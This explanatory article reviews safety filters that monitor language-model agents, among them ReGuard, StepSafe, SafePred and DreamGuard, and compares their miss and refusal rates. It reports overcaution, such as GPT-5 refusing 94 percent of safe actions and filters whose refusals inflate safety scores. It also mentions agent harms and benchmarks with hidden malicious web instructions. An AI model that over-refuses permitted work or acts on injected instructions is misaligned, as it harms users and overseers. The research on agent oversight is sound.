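A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when other software acts on that text by running a command, sending an email or clicking a button. Developers usually call a safety filter for such an agent a guardrail. Most guardrails classify the text and block text that resembles forbidden content, but the same text can have very different consequences depending on the situation. For example, a command that deletes a folder is harmless if a copy exists but may be disastrous otherwise.

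*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the safety filter design used in robotics to language-model agents. In one test case, a shopping agent must get an overfull cart below a $50 budget before checkout, with a limited number of removals.

| Part of the filter | Car and wall | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Cart contents and removals left, which the agent reads from the page's text |
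| Action | Braking or accelerating | Text that selects an item to remove |
| Failure set | Contact with the wall | A cart over budget at checkout |
| Unsafe set | Too close to stop | Too far over budget for the removals left |
| Backup policy | Full braking | Removing items that bring the total down in time |

Suppose the cart is $40 over budget, the agent can remove only two more items, and the three most expensive items cost $25, $20 and $8. Removing the $25 and $20 items brings the cart within budget. If the agent removes the $8 item first, the cart is still $32 over budget with one removal left, and no single item costs that much. The agent can then no longer meet the budget, even though the total has just fallen and nothing has been bought.

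### Learning safety from outcomes

ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues' filter, is a small language model that serves as both monitor and backup policy. It is trained with the discounted worst-case equation of Fisac and colleagues, treating the model's encoding of the preceding text as the state and the agent's output as the action. For the shopping agent, the margin to failure is the budget minus the cart total, so the filter learns from outcomes in the simulated shop and needs no labels on the text.

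A language model gives every next token a score, which normally reflects how likely the token is. Training turns these scores into safety values. The backup policy picks the tokens with the highest values, and it takes over when the agent's proposed action has a negative value. A model trained only for safety can start writing gibberish, so Pandya and colleagues restrict it to tokens that were likely under the original model.

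Their main test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around two obstacles. The language model reads distances and angles as text and chooses a steering command. For this task, the researchers extended the equation so that the filter also learned to reach the goal. The table shows how each system performed when it steered the whole way.

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
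|---|---|---|
| Filter that receives the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor. It refused only 1 percent of safe actions, but its miss rate was 44 percent. A miss is an accepted action after which ReGuard's own backup policy failed to keep the car safe, so this rate means that ReGuard often overestimated its ability to recover. GPT-5 missed 8 percent of unsafe actions but refused 94 percent of safe ones.

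In the shopping task, ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. The small model it was built from met it from five, and GPT-4o met it from seven without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems reliably.

### When refusal is not enough

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a filter that only detects and refuses. They trained a classifier modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, to predict whether the car's next step would end in failure. When it predicted failure, the simulation stopped.

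This filter had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the car could crash. But the agents reached the goal no more often than without a filter. A real car keeps moving when its controller takes no action, so it still needs a backup policy.

Adding a trained recovery policy to the classifier barely helped. The classifier predicted only one step ahead, so its warnings often came too late to avoid the danger. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every agent it supervised, including models larger than the one it was trained with.

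A backup policy may also have to act through another person. In one test, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by a second language model, whenever the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. When the driver was instructed to follow only urgent advice, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 percent, although ReGuard intervened on 72.4 percent of steps. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so this experiment mainly tested how well it could persuade the driver.

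### Choosing the moment to intervene

ReGuard's training needs a simulator that reports how close each outcome is to failure. Few office tasks have one, so *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter on recordings of agents at work. Before each action, the filter lets the agent continue, stops it or asks a question.

Each unsafe recording has three markers. The signal is the first action that reveals the danger, the boundary is the action that breaks a rule, and the last preventable step is the last chance to avert the harm. Suppose an agent must not share customers' home addresses outside the company. Training would score the filter's choices like this:

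| Agent's proposed action | Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the sales figures | Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Look up home addresses for an outside firm's report | Signal | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Paste the addresses into the report | Boundary | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Attach the report to an email | After the boundary | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Send the email | Last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

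The filter goes through each recording eight times, and training compares the score of each choice only with other choices at the same point. A later mistake therefore can't count against an earlier correct decision. Safe steps greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so training gives the two groups equal total weight.

A human takeover marks a danger only after someone has reacted to it. Gu and colleagues avoid this delay by having a language model read each finished recording and label the dangers in hindsight. A second model receives each proposed label and only the part of the recording visible at the labelled step, then accepts, corrects or rejects the label. Software also checks that quoted evidence matches the recording and that no label refers to later events.

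Both the labeller and the checker are language models, so the checker can miss errors that the labeller also makes. Gu and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring 14 filters. One counted any alarm during an unsafe run as a catch, and the other counted only alarms up to the step marked as the last preventable one. For 12 filters, the two scores differed by at most 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that the markers are rarely too early, but the comparison can't detect markers that are too late, because the scores would agree perfectly if every marker were at the end of its run.

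The main test used 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. In the table, a filter misses an unsafe run if it doesn't intervene by the last step at which the harm could be prevented, and refuses a safe run if it intervenes even once. Both rates are shares of whole runs, not single actions.

| Filter | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
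| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepGuard, an earlier step-by-step filter | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| ShieldAgent, a classifier for whole runs | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model | 18.0% | 17.5% |

The smaller StepSafe model beat StepGuard on both measures, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training, did better than either. The smaller StepSafe model was tested on 327 pairs of runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run on the same task, and judged both runs correctly in 75.5 percent of the pairs.

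Gu and colleagues call an intervention timely if it comes at the last preventable step or one step before, and early if it comes sooner. The smaller model intervened in time in 59 percent of unsafe runs, early in 20 percent, and too late or not at all in 21 percent. The definition doesn't quite match how training is scored. Asking about the address lookup earns the full point in training but counts as early in the test, because it comes three steps before the email.

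The recordings also don't change in response to the filter, so the results don't show whether an agent could finish its task safely after the filter asked a question or stopped it.

### Forecasting the result of a computer action

Some computer actions cause trouble only much later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main version of Python to get one project working. Other software depends on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

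The safety filter SafePred uses a large language model as its world model. Before each action, this model describes the likely next screen and the action's long-term effect on the task, and lists any safety rules the action would break. If the action's risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and plan.

SafePred raised the share of runs that followed the safety rules from 54.8 to 97.6 percent on a benchmark where web pages contained hidden malicious instructions. Task completion rose from 63.1 to 97.6 percent. On labelled steps from the same benchmark, the filter refused 4.5 percent of safe actions, but Chen and colleagues do not report what share of unsafe actions it missed.

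Other researchers later tested SafePred. Gu and colleagues found that a small version missed 36.1 percent of unsafe runs and refused 34.8 percent of safe ones. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared SafePred with their own filter, DreamGuard, which is closer to the robotics designs. DreamGuard compresses the run so far into a latent representation, predicts the next one, and scores both immediate and accumulating danger. Its thresholds are set by conformal calibration on safe runs, which limits false alarms but not misses.

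| Benchmark | SafePred: missed | SafePred: refused | DreamGuard: missed | DreamGuard: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 63.0% | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 66.5% | 5.1% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 62.5% | 1.2% | 25.8% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 85.3% | 30.8% | 22.8% | 9.8% |

These percentages are again shares of whole runs, and an alarm at any point in a run counts as a catch. DreamGuard was trained and calibrated only on SafetyDrift, where the percentages are consistent with a test set of just 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On the other benchmarks, it missed about a quarter of unsafe runs, and its refusal rate was well above its rate on SafetyDrift. The comparison tests SafePred only as a detector and leaves out the revisions that are central to its design. SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds per check, while DreamGuard averaged 25 milliseconds.

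*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to phone agents, using a model trained to describe the next screen before the agent taps. The reported scores imply that, in a test on 102 unsafe and 102 safe recordings, the model missed 21 percent of the unsafe ones and refused 40 percent of the safe ones. The model received each complete recording, which a live filter would not have.

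### What carries over from robots

Language-model agents need a way to predict the consequences of their actions and a workable backup policy as much as robots do. But their designers often lack equivalents of the measured state, tested physical model and reliable brake that robot engineers can use.

ReGuard was tested on a driving task that supplied exact distances and a shopping page that listed every price. But an office agent may lack information about whether a folder has a backup or who can open a shared file. There is also no obvious formula for how close the agent is to breaching someone's privacy.

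A language model's forecast of an office task is harder to check than a braking model, which engineers can test on a track. A better safety score doesn't prove that the forecasts were useful. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with and without a filter that blocks actions when it predicts a violation. In digital office tasks, the filter raised every agent's safety score by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used more than six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, only one agent completed more tasks safely with the filter.

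Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanations in one agent's forecasts with irrelevant text. Its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the forecasts, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7, but an agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule.

One advantage of software over a physical machine is that engineers can sometimes try an action in a separate copy of the system. Zhao and colleagues also tested this and got a safety score of 84.7, compared with 85.1 for ordinary forecasts. Trying one action shows its immediate result, but a later action can still cause harm.

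An agent may also have no safe way to stop. It can usually wait before sending an email, but stopping halfway through a database transfer could leave the data unusable. DreamGuard provides no replacement action, and SeerGuard ends the task. SafePred has the same agent try again, and its published procedure specifies no other backup if the attempts run out.

Of these systems, only ReGuard learned its monitor and backup policy together, so only its score estimates whether the agent can still avoid a violation. When the shopping agent has two removals left, removing the $8 item breaks no rule, so a filter that checks for violations would accept the removal unless its forecast extended to the checkout.
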